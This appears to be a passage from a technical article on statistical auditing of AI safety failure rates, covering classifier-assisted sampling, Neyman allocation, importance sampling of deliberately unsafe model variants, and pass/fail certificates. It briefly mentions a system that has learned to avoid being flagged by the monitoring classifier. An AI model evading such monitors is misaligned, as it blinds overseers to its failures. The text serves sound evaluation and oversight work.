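A classifier can save fewer expert labels when the supply of outputs is limited. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* includes a study of two types of pancreatic cell in which the best predictions had a K of 0.98. The floor was about 16 expert labels, compared with 785 for direct labelling. But the plan allowed for only 500 unlabelled cells, so it still needed 306 labels. That made 806 cells in total, slightly more than the 785 direct labelling would have used, and even perfect predictions couldn't have made up for having too few cells. This limit matters for audits of logged conversations in a narrow category, but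 much less when the system can generate new outputs on demand.

### Planning with an uncertain K

The auditor needs a value of K before the audit starts, and can easily get it wrong. The classifier's published sensitivity and specificity are not enough to calculate K, because K also depends on the failure rate. Developers often test safety classifiers on sets with similar numbers of good and bad outputs. The running example's classifier has a K of 0.72 on a set in which half the outputs are failures, but with the same error rates its K is 0.41 when the failure rate is 5%.

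An auditor who planned with 0.72 would run 138 checks instead of 288. The standard error would be about 1.44 percentage points instead of the target of 1, so the 95% interval would extend 2.8 points on either side of the estimate instead of 2. The estimate would still be sound, and an interval computed from the audit's own data would correctly be wider.

A pilot on the system under audit avoids this mistake, but its estimate of K is very noisy. A pilot of 100 random checks contains about five failures. If it contains seven failures, all flagged, and three false alarms, the estimate of K is 0.68. If it contains four failures, three of them flagged, and six false alarms, the estimate is 0.22. Neither result would be surprising for the running example's classifier.

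Guessing K too low is safer than guessing it too high. With an assumed K of 0.2, the auditor would buy 386 checks and spend about $7,840, roughly $1,930 more than necessary. The extra money is not entirely wasted, because the standard error falls to 0.87 points. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or repeating the calculation over a plausible range. The auditor can also keep checking until the interval is narrow enough, but this requires a stopping rule designed for repeated looks at the data.

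*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* tested its planning formulas on three medical datasets, including the pancreatic cells. The target was an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and the planned studies detected it 81 to 87% of the time when simulated on held-out data. This supports the formulas, but it is weaker evidence that they work with small pilots, because these pilots had between 727 and 5,090 labelled items and were in most cases larger than the gold-standard samples they were used to plan. An auditor who had already done that many checks could often just report the result.

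Estimating the classifier's quality from the same few checks also adds variance to the final estimate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance of tuned prediction-powered inference in small samples. With normally distributed data and unlimited labels, the tuned estimator has lower variance than direct checking only if K exceeds 1/(n − 2). If the classifier is worthless, the tuned estimator is slightly worse than direct checking, because the estimated weight is never exactly zero.

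For an audit with 288 checks the threshold is about 0.0035, which hardly matters. With 20 checks it is 0.056. (Yes-or-no data with few failures are far from normal, so these are rough guides.)

Intervals are a more serious problem in small samples. The usual variance formula treats the estimated weight as if the auditor had known it in advance, so the interval is always narrower than the direct one, even when the true error is larger. In an experiment on protein data with 20 gold-standard labels and a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that intervals computed this way contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the gold-standard labels alone. They address this by choosing the weight on one half of the checks and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This restored coverage to about the level of direct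 checking but made the intervals wider.

### Why a judge rarely saves more than half

Real savings have usually been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, an early test of the method on machine-written text, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. They combined these with automatic scores of the time, such as ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference answer. The corrected estimates needed only 7 to 13% fewer human judgements than direct evaluation. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator could guarantee a better result from the same scores.

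Weak metrics and disagreement among the human raters both limited the gain. For most of the questions asked, the disagreement was about as large as the real variation in quality between texts, and no metric can predict that noise. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that a perfect metric with the same raters would limit the gain to a factor of between 2.4 and 7.3, while the existing metrics with noiseless raters would give a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

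Language models are far better judges than ROUGE, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved a limit on how many gold-standard labels they can save. The limit depends on the evaluated model's score and the judge's agreement rate. The score is the share of the model's outputs that are good, or one minus the failure rate. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If the agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the model's score, K is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of gold-standard labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

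In terms of an audit, the condition is that the classifier makes mistakes at least as often as the system fails.

The proof has two parts. In the first, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, to show that none has lower variance than the tuned estimator with its best weight. The classifier's labels can therefore at best reduce the number of checks to 1 − K times the number that direct estimation needs. The second part shows that K can't exceed one half.

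They do this by maximising K over all the error rates that the condition allows. One of their appendix proofs contains a shorter argument:

1. Let r be the true failure rate among the outputs that received a given verdict. The variation that the verdicts leave unexplained is the average of r(1 − r) over all outputs.
2. The quantity 2r(1 − r) is the chance that two random outputs with the same verdict differ in their true status. If the judge errs at least as often as the system fails, the average of this quantity is at least p.
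3. The unexplained variation is then at least p/2. The total variation is p(1 − p), which is less than p, so more than half of it is unexplained and K is below one half.

The best case under this condition is a judge that catches every failure and raises one false alarm for each, so half of its flags are correct. At a 5% failure rate, its K is 0.47, and K approaches 0.5 as failures become rarer. The running example's classifier, with an error rate of 5.25%, only just meets the condition, and its K of 0.41 is not far below the best case.

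Safety audits usually meet the condition by a wide margin. A system that breaks a rule once in 1,000 outputs is "99.9% accurate" at keeping it, and few judges are right 99.9% of the time. A judge may understand the rule much better than the system does and still be less accurate, because it is easier to avoid harmful outputs nearly all the time than to never misjudge one. Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that outperform their judges, but in a safety audit the system only has to break the rule rarely enough for the condition to hold.

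The limit of one half overstates what a classifier can save for such systems. If failures are rare and the classifier makes k mistakes for every failure, K can be at most about 1/(1 + k). K reaches this bound if all the mistakes are false alarms. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the running example's classifier makes about 50 mistakes for every failure. Its K is 0.015, so it could save at most 1.5% of the checks.

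A more general version of the theorem covers judges that are better than the evaluated model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below one, the gain is at most a factor of 2/ε. The approximation for rare failures gives a somewhat stricter limit. Under that limit, to cut the checks tenfold for a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs, the judge must err no more than about once in 9,000.

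The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, an unbiased estimator, and an auditor who treats the judge as a black box and ignores the content of the prompts. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for the tuned estimator. Constrained maximum likelihood allows some bias, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Savings measured with modern judges

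Dorner and colleagues also used real data to calculate the largest possible gains. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading another model. The gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where human experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers, the gain from using GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

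When Llama 3.1 405B, acting as the judge, graded MMLU answers with probabilities instead of firm choices, the gain rose for every model it graded. For the weaker Llama 3 70B, the gain slightly exceeded two. An auditor whose classifier outputs a score should therefore use that score instead of reducing it to a flag.

These figures are upper limits computed from the correlation between judge and truth, so they are stronger evidence that large savings are unusual than of how much any one auditor would save. None of the benchmarks involves rare failures. The closest case is the melanoma study in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, where 1.8% of skin images showed the disease. The best predictor ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time, but K was below 0.05. Using the predictor with 10,000 unlabelled images reduced the number of expert labels needed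 from 1,334 to 1,296, a saving of 3%.

### Does the limit hold for unequal checking rates?

All the savings so far depend on the auditor picking outputs for checking at random, at the same rate for all outputs. Dorner and colleagues state that their theorem covers only this kind of sampling. If the auditor divides the outputs into *strata*, groups sampled at their own rates, the limit still holds within each stratum where the judge errs at least as often as the evaluated model. A judge that is worse than the model overall could be better in some strata, and could save more than half of the checks there.

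They looked for such cases by treating the 57 subjects of MMLU as strata. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain stayed below two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. But each subject was compared with direct checking of the same subject, so these figures don't include any gain from checking some strata more heavily than others.

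That gain can be large if the strata are the classifier's own verdicts. The label is constant within each stratum, so it produces no saving there for the theorem to limit. The saving comes from moving checks from the unflagged outputs, nearly all of which are good, to the flagged ones, about half of which are failures. The running example's classifier meets the theorem's condition, but unequal checking rates can still save well over half of the checks.

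## Choosing which outputs to check when failures are rare

Take a system that breaks the rule once in 1,000 outputs, and a classifier that flags 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. On average, a million outputs would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All outputs | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

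The classifier narrows the search a great deal. About 1 in 12 flagged outputs is a failure, compared with about 1 in 9,900 unflagged outputs. But K is only 0.07 because false alarms outnumber caught failures eleven to one.

Suppose the auditor wants a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, which would give a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.16%. Direct checking takes 11,100 checks and costs $222,000. Uniform random checking still takes about 10,280 checks, even with unlimited classifier labels and the tuned estimator. Only about 112 of those checks would fall on flagged outputs, and the remaining 10,170 or so would find about one failure in total. The auditor can reach the same standard error with far fewer checks by choosing how many flagged outputs to check instead of leaving that number to chance.

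### Neyman allocation

The estimate itself stays the same as Tenenbein's, and only the number of checks in each stratum changes.

When labels are plentiful, a stratum adds W²S²/n to the variance of the estimate. W is the stratum's share of all outputs, n is the number of checks in it, and S is the standard deviation of the true results within it, which is √(r(1 − r)) for a stratum with failure rate r. One more check in the stratum lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². At the best split this reduction is the same in every stratum, by the same reasoning as for the split between checks and labels. The number of checks in each stratum should therefore be proportional to W × S. This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the same Jerzy Neyman. Substituting it into the variance gives the total number of checks:

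checks needed = (sum of W × S over all strata)² / (standard error)².

For the 1-in-1,000 system:

| | Share of outputs (W) | Failure rate | S | W × S | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.089% | 8.26% | 0.275 | 0.00300 | 23% |
| Not flagged | 98.911% | 0.0101% | 0.0101 | 0.00994 | 77% |

The sum of the products is 0.01294, so the auditor needs about 1,860 checks instead of 11,100. The flagged outputs, 1.1% of the total, receive 23% of the checks. Most checks still go to unflagged outputs because the missed failures could be anywhere among them.

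With 50,000 labels instead of an unlimited supply, the audit needs about 1,890 checks: 438 of the roughly 545 flagged outputs and 1,454 of the other 49,455. It would cost about $38,800, which is 83% less than direct checking.

The running example also benefits, though less. At a 5% failure rate, 134 checks and about 5,200 labels give a standard error of one percentage point for about $2,780. For the same precision, uniform double sampling costs $5,910 and direct checking costs $9,500.

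Unequal checking rates also change what makes a classifier good. The table shows how many checks an audit of the 1-in-1,000 system would need with different classifiers, assuming unlimited labels.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Uniform checking | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10,280 | 1,860 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 6,370 | 1,330 |
| 99% | 99% | 10,120 | 440 |
| 99% | 95% | 10,900 | 1,140 |

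False alarms are the more harmful error under uniform checking, but missed failures are worse under Neyman allocation, because a false alarm takes only one check while a missed failure is mixed in with nearly a million good outputs. The classifier in the last row raises five times as many false alarms as the one in the first row and is nearly useless under uniform checking, yet it needs about 40% fewer checks when the auditor can vary the rates. An auditor who plans to use unequal rates should therefore set the classifier's threshold low.

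The 440 checks in the table are enough only if the auditor already knows the classifier's sensitivity from another source. Half of them would go to unflagged outputs, and those 220 checks would almost certainly find no failures whether the sensitivity was 99% or 90%.

### What one unflagged failure does to the estimate

When outputs have different chances of being checked, a raw count of failures is misleading. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects it by dividing each failure by the chance that the auditor would check that output:

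estimate of p = (1/N) × sum over failures found of (1 / checking probability).

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimator under its usual name, Horvitz–Thompson. The estimator is right on average as long as every output has a known, non-zero chance of being checked. With two strata and a fixed number of checks in each, it gives the same result as the stratified estimate above.

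In the audit with 50,000 labels, experts check about 80% of flagged outputs and 2.9% of unflagged ones. Each flagged failure they find therefore counts as 1.24 failures in the estimate, and each unflagged one counts as 34. They would typically find 36 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, giving an estimated failure rate of 0.09%. Finding one unflagged failure would raise the estimate to 0.16%.

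The true rate is 0.1%. About 86% of such audits would find no unflagged failures, and their estimates would be slightly low on average. The rest would find at least one, and their estimates would usually be far too high. These errors average out over many audits, but an auditor normally runs only one.

The reported standard error can also be far too small. If the sample contains no unflagged failures, the usual formula estimates the variance among unflagged outputs as zero. Suppose the auditor plans for a classifier that catches 90% of failures, but it catches only 50%. In about 48% of audits, the 1,454 unflagged checks would contain no failures. The estimated failure rate would then be about 0.05%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.03% to 0.07%, which excludes the true rate. Ruling out a high failure rate among unflagged outputs requires an upper confidence limit designed for samples with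 no failures, which the next section covers.

If auditors check more unflagged outputs than they would under Neyman allocation, each one has less weight in the estimate. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise if the classifier is as good as expected, but limits the error if it isn't. It also helps when a system has learned to avoid being flagged.

### From flags to scores

Most classifiers produce a score that is then converted into a flag, and auditors can use the score to divide the unflagged outputs further. Suppose the tenth of unflagged outputs with the highest scores contains 90 of the 100 missed failures per million. Treating that tenth as its own stratum would cut the number of checks from 1,860 to about 890, split roughly equally among the three strata.

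*Active sampling* gives every output its own checking probability. If a score r is an accurate probability of failure, the best checking probability is proportional to √(r(1 − r)), which is Neyman allocation with very narrow strata. An output with a 50% chance of failure would then be about 5 times as likely to be checked as one with a 1% chance, and 50 times as likely as one with a 0.01% chance.

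Classifier scores are often not accurate probabilities. The estimate is still unbiased, because the auditor divides by the checking probabilities actually used. But its variance can become very large, especially when the classifier confidently gives failures low scores.

### Taking the cost of labels into account

The cost-optimal method of Angelopoulos and colleagues jointly chooses the number of outputs to label and the probability of checking each one. Their estimator starts with the classifier's label for every output. For each checked output, it adds the difference between the gold-standard result and the label, divided by that output's probability of being checked. The estimate is the average of the resulting values over all outputs.

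The best probability of checking an output is proportional to the square root of its label's expected squared error, up to a cutoff above which experts check every output. The multiplier depends on the relative prices of labels and checks and on how variable the true results are. No formula gives the cutoff, but a simple search over possible values finds it.

Because this estimator has no tuning weight, the auditor in the running example would check every output under the fixed-rate rule from the previous section. Under the active rule, using only the flags, the auditor would instead check every flagged output and about 11% of the unflagged ones. The auditor would label about 880 outputs, check about 169 of them and spend $3,400, or 36% of the cost of direct checking.

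That is still more than the $2,780 for Neyman allocation, because a flag is a poor estimate of the truth when half of flags are false alarms. The two methods cost the same if the auditor replaces the classifier's label for each output with the failure rate in its stratum (48.6% for flagged outputs and 0.55% for unflagged ones). For the 1-in-1,000 system, this replacement makes almost no difference because experts already check nearly every flagged output.

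Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on votes between chatbot answers and on a question-answering system. In the first test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The expensive rater was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged each pair ten times. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained on comparisons between other chatbots. The active method needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive rater alone to reach a root-mean-square error of five percentage points.

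The checking probabilities in that test came from comparisons between other chatbots. An auditor without such data has a *cold-start* problem, because the best probabilities depend on how often the classifier is wrong, which is unknown before any checks. To handle this, the researchers sent the first 200 outputs to the expensive rater and estimated the probabilities from those. The method still beat direct checking, but by less. On the question-answering data, where humans were the expensive raters, varying the checking rate did only slightly better than the best fixed rate. Calculations using the classifier's true errors showed that much larger gains were possible, so the limitation was the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty.

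(For the real data they also calibrated the classifier's probabilities and added a tuning weight after collecting the results, so these experiments don't test the plain estimator.)

The cold start is a bigger problem for safety audits than these results suggest. In the running example, 200 initial checks are more than the whole Neyman audit needs. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 200 random checks would contain no failures 82% of the time, and would provide almost no information about which failures the classifier misses. Reusing error rates from an earlier audit is probably better. If those rates are wrong for the new system, the estimate loses precision but remains unbiased.

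### Where unequal rates help and where they backfire

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studied audits that use a model's stated confidence in its answers to form strata. It used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only multiple-choice exam, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The models stated a probability that each answer was correct. The researchers divided the answers into up to five confidence bands, revealed the correct answers for a random sample from each band, and repeated this 5,000 times for each audit size and allocation method.

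The models' confidence was often far too high. On MMMU-Pro all eight models were overconfident on average, in one case by 59.6 percentage points. This did not bias the audits, since confidence only determined the strata. The allocation made a large difference, though. With 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 80.54%, the typical errors were:

| How the checks were divided | Root-mean-square error |
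|---|---|
| Equal numbers in each band | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to the size of the band | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations | 2.41 points |

The comparison omits simple random checking, whose error would be about 2.8 points. Checking equal numbers of answers from each confidence band is much less accurate than ignoring confidence, because most answers fell into one band, which received too few checks. Neyman allocation hardly improved on proportional allocation, even with perfect information. GPT-5.5 got about 19% of the questions wrong, so wrong answers were common enough that concentrating checks on doubtful answers gained little.

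When failures are rare, almost all of the gain comes from checking flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates. Proportional allocation, which divides checks according to the size of each group, would still take about 10,280 checks for the 1-in-1,000 system because it produces the same mix of outputs as a random sample.

Choi and colleagues also compared direct checking with using a second model as judge and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even when the judge's calibration data was split ideally between right and wrong answers, the corrected judge needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro. This fits the earlier finding that the correction often does worse than ignoring the judge.

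Sampling strata at unequal rates can make estimates less accurate if the rates rely on overconfident scores. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) evaluated 19 question-answering systems on whether the cited evidence supported their answers. They divided each system's answers into ten strata by an automatic score and used the scores to predict where human verdicts would vary most, sampling those strata at higher rates. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems and increased it for six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

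For the system with the largest increase, answers in the top stratum had scores close to 1, so the predicted failure rate was almost zero and the method cut the stratum's checks from 25 to 5. But 23% of those answers were unsupported. Safety classifiers can fail in the same way, by scoring harmful outputs as almost certainly harmless.

Making the scores less extreme before using them is a simple precaution. When Liu and colleagues pushed the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases, which included human preference data as well as the 19 systems. Pulling the probabilities towards the middle reduced the error in 20. Similarly, Fogliato and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, Neyman allocation based on a model's raw confidence sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. With calibrated predictions from a stronger model, it consistently did at least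 as well as random sampling, and on some tasks its mean squared error was more than ten times lower.

Liu and colleagues tested running a pilot on the system under audit and using its results to decide where the remaining checks went. The pilot took at least a fifth of the budget. For all 19 systems, this did worse than using the scores alone. Averaging the two allocations did better than the scores alone for 17 systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time.

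Part of the problem is that a simple average of all checks in a stratum would tend to underestimate a low failure rate. If the stratum's pilot happens to contain no failures, the auditor makes few further checks there, so the pilot's failure rate of zero keeps a large weight in the average. If the pilot contains several failures, the auditor makes many further checks, which reduce the pilot's weight.

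Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the pilot results only for the pilot outputs and estimating the rest of the stratum from the later checks. Their pilot takes ten outputs per stratum and adds half a success and half a failure to the results, so that no stratum appears to have zero variance. This works for common errors, but in the 1-in-1,000 example, ten clean unflagged outputs would give an estimated failure rate of 4.5%, when the true rate is 0.01%. If one of the ten flagged outputs failed, the rule would send less than 2% of later checks to flagged outputs. The audit would then need about 6,700 checks instead of 1,860.

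### Applications with rare failures

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) offers the closest test to a rare-failure audit. It aims to estimate how often deployed classifiers make mistakes. Its method divides the checks among strata in proportion to their size, but within each stratum it is more likely to check items that a score marks as doubtful. It avoids Neyman allocation because estimating each stratum's variance would take many labels.

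One dataset, from a private source, had 342,035 items and an error rate of 0.44%, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. The table shows how many times lower the mean squared error was than with random sampling.

| Method | 500 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strata only | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Scores only | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Strata and scores | 6.3 | 4.5 |

These gains are substantial, but the table comes from selected configurations in a larger grid that varied the strata and how strongly the scores influenced sampling. An auditor would have to choose a configuration without seeing the results. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

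*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses similar methods every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system then samples items with a probability that rises with both views and risk score, labels the sample, and weights each sampled item by the inverse of its sampling probability.

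Because of this weighting, the estimate doesn't depend on the thresholds that Pinterest uses to remove content. A worse risk score should widen the interval without shifting the estimate. When the team replaces a scoring model, it checks this by running both versions and comparing the results.

| Policy area | Increase in violations per sampled item | Labels per day | Smallest detectable weekly change |
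|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The increases are relative to sampling by views alone, and the detectable changes are relative to the average rate for each policy. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential.

Finding more failures per check does not reduce the number of checks needed by the same factor. In the 1-in-1,000 example, Neyman allocation finds about 19 times as many failures per check as random checking, but reduces the number of checks only sixfold. The extra failures are mostly flagged ones with small weights, while much of the uncertainty comes from the few unflagged ones with large weights. At Pinterest, a few heavily weighted items can likewise sway a daily estimate, particularly for very rare violations. The team keeps the sampled items so that people can investigate such cases.

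The system also differs from double sampling in that a language model labels the sampled items. Experts approve the model's instructions, test it on items they have labelled themselves, and check a random part of its daily work. The main estimate does not correct for the model's errors, although the paper gives the Rogan–Gladen formula as an option. An auditor who needs the true rate, not just its trend, would have to add gold-standard checks.

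### Generating rare failures instead of searching for them

The methods so far choose among outputs that already exist. Another group of methods changes how the outputs are generated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response to a particular prompt. They proceed as follows:

1. Alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often.
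2. Generate responses from this unsafe version and have an automated judge label each one.
3. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that generated it.
4. Average these weights over all responses, counting harmless ones as zero.

This is *importance sampling*, and the weights correct for uneven sampling, as inverse-probability weights do in an audit. Making the model more unsafe produces more harmful responses, but if it differs too much from the original, a few responses with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the unsafe model with the original, or switch back to the original partway through a response, and search for the settings that work best.

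They tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests. Its estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Checking only one response per request is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response, but with ordinary sampling it did so for 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

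Newer methods target even rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead of its activations. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, they report average efficiency gains of more than 800 times over ordinary sampling in the settings that were easiest to verify, using models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. It shifts sampling effort towards informative partial responses while the original model is still generating them.

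Importance sampling reduces the number of responses the model must generate, rather than the number of expert checks, as double sampling does. Angell and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as correct and acknowledge that its mistakes can distort the result. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of good responses, a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be measured as about 1 in 100. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack.

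An auditor with that access could combine the two approaches by sending a random sample of the generated responses to experts. Each response's weight would be the product of its weights from the two stages, so one harmful response that the judge missed and the unsafe version rarely produced could outweigh the rest of the sample.

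## From an estimated failure rate to a certificate

An auditor can use an estimate of 5.35%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 7.1%, to judge roughly how often a system breaks the rule. Often someone must then make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release the system, and wants to know how likely that decision is to be wrong. A *certificate* is a statement that the failure rate is below a set limit. The procedure that produces it has a known maximum probability of passing a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit.

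To issue a certificate, the auditor starts from the *null hypothesis* that the failure rate is at or above the limit, L. The system passes only if its results would be unlikely for a system that bad. This caps the chance of wrongly passing a system, usually at 5%. A system below the limit can still fail the audit by bad luck, and the auditor can make this less likely only by collecting more or better data. A failed audit therefore doesn't show that the system is over the limit.

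The simplest certificate uses gold-standard checks alone. Suppose the maximum allowed failure rate is 10% and experts check 200 outputs. For a system exactly at the limit, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so about 5% of samples would have a failure rate below 6.5% (10% − 1.645 × 2.1 points). The auditor therefore passes the system if at most 13 of the 200 outputs are failures. The running example's system, with a true failure rate of 5%, would pass about 84% of the time.

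### The noisy hypothesis test

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to the classifier's flags. Their *noisy hypothesis test* has four steps.

1. Experts check n random outputs that the classifier has also labelled. The auditor uses them to estimate the sensitivity and the false-positive rate.
2. The auditor translates the limit into a flag rate, T = L × sensitivity + (1 − L) × false-positive rate. A system exactly at the limit would have this flag rate.
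3. The auditor subtracts a safety margin from T to get the pass mark.
4. The classifier labels N other outputs, and the system passes if the flagged share is below the pass mark.

With s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of failures and good outputs among the checks, the margin is

1.645 × √( T(1 − T)/N + L² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ ).

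The three terms account for chance variation in the N labels, uncertainty about the sensitivity, and uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Increasing N reduces only the first term.

In the running example with a 10% limit, T is 13.5%. If the auditor has 10,000 labels and 200 checks, ten of which found failures, the margin is 2.9 points and the pass mark is 10.6%. About two thirds of the variance in the margin comes from the false-positive rate. The system's expected flag rate is 9.25%, so it would pass about 79% of the time. The auditor would have done better to use the same 200 checks directly, without the classifier.

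Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test beats direct testing in large samples:

(s − f)² > [ L² × s(1 − s)/p + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ].

In the running example, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23, so the noisy test does worse. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of good outputs, the two sides would be 0.79 and 0.56, and the noisy test would do better. The two sides are equal at a false-positive rate of about 2.2%.

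For a system right at the limit, the condition reduces to K > ½. The Rogan–Gladen correction beats direct checking above the same threshold, because the noisy test is that correction in the form of a test. The requirement is stricter for systems that are better than the limit, since their checks contain fewer failures for estimating the sensitivity. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the noisy test can lose its advantage by chance. This happens if the 200 checks contain six or fewer failures instead of the expected ten, as they would in about one audit in eight.

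An auditor can also base a test on the tuned prediction-powered estimate by comparing it with L minus 1.645 standard errors. The table gives large-sample approximations of how often the 5% system would pass under a 10% limit, with 200 checks and 10,000 labels.

| Test | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84% | 84% |
| Noisy hypothesis test | 79% | 98% |
| Tuned prediction-powered test | 99% | over 99.9% |

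The experiments by Feng and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested small language models that classified toxic comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and hateful tweets (the Hate Speech Offensive dataset), counting wrong classifications as failures. They also tested Alpaca-7B's answers in the SafeRLHF dataset, counting unsafe answers as failures. They used larger open models as judges and redrew the samples 1,000 times for each setting.

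All the tests kept wrong passes near the 5% cap. The noisy test far outperformed direct testing when the judge was good, and it also did relatively well when the model under test was weak. Prediction-powered tests were usually more powerful still, especially with poor judges, although some versions did no better than the noisy test in simulations with very good judges. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power in exchange for an explicit account of the judge's errors, which helps in choosing a judge. But an auditor can report the judge's estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate alongside a prediction-powered certificate, so there is little reason to use the noisy test for the certificate itself.

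### How well the 5% cap holds in small samples

Feng and colleagues describe their control of wrong passes as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem caps the chance of a wrong pass at 5% plus an error term proportional to 1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀. With ten failures among the checks, 1/√n₁ is 0.32. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't rule out an error term larger than 5%. The proof also approximates the scatter of the estimates by a normal distribution, which they acknowledge may be less precise when failures are rare.

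The direct test above shows the problem. A system exactly at the 10% limit has a 5.7% chance of 13 or fewer failures in 200 checks, slightly over the cap. Many auditors would compute the standard error from the sample instead of from the limit, as Feng and colleagues do in their prediction-powered tests. The direct version of that test passes a system with up to 14 failures, which raises the chance of a wrong pass to 9.3%. When a sample has few failures by luck, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both too low, and both errors make a wrong pass more likely.

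The noisy test is also weak when the classifier happens to flag every failure among the checks, because the estimated uncertainty about its sensitivity is then zero. With ten failures and a true sensitivity of 90%, this happens in 35% of audits. In one of the paper's examples from the tweet data, a small sample led the test to pass a model that misclassified 41% of tweets, although the limit was 30%. Among the 25 checked tweets, the judge caught all eight errors but also flagged 9 of the 17 correct answers. This raised the translated limit to 67%, and the model passed because its flag rate was about 45%.

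In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find which intervals keep their stated coverage in small evaluations. The resulting software package, evalstats, chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. For evaluations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data. Arawjo also considers the standard 95% interval unrealistic for small, custom test sets.

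Correcting for the judge's bias doesn't remove the problem, because the auditor estimates the correction from an even smaller set of human labels. If the interval method is unreliable at that size, so is the corrected result. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items or 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using if K is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if K is below 0.2. The classifier in the running example has a K of 0.41, just above the threshold for use.

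A minimum of 15 labels offers little protection when failures are rare. If a system fails 5% of the time, 46% of audits that check 15 outputs will contain no failures. The standard interval then runs from 0% to 0%, and so does the bootstrap interval, because resampling a set of good outputs can only produce good outputs.

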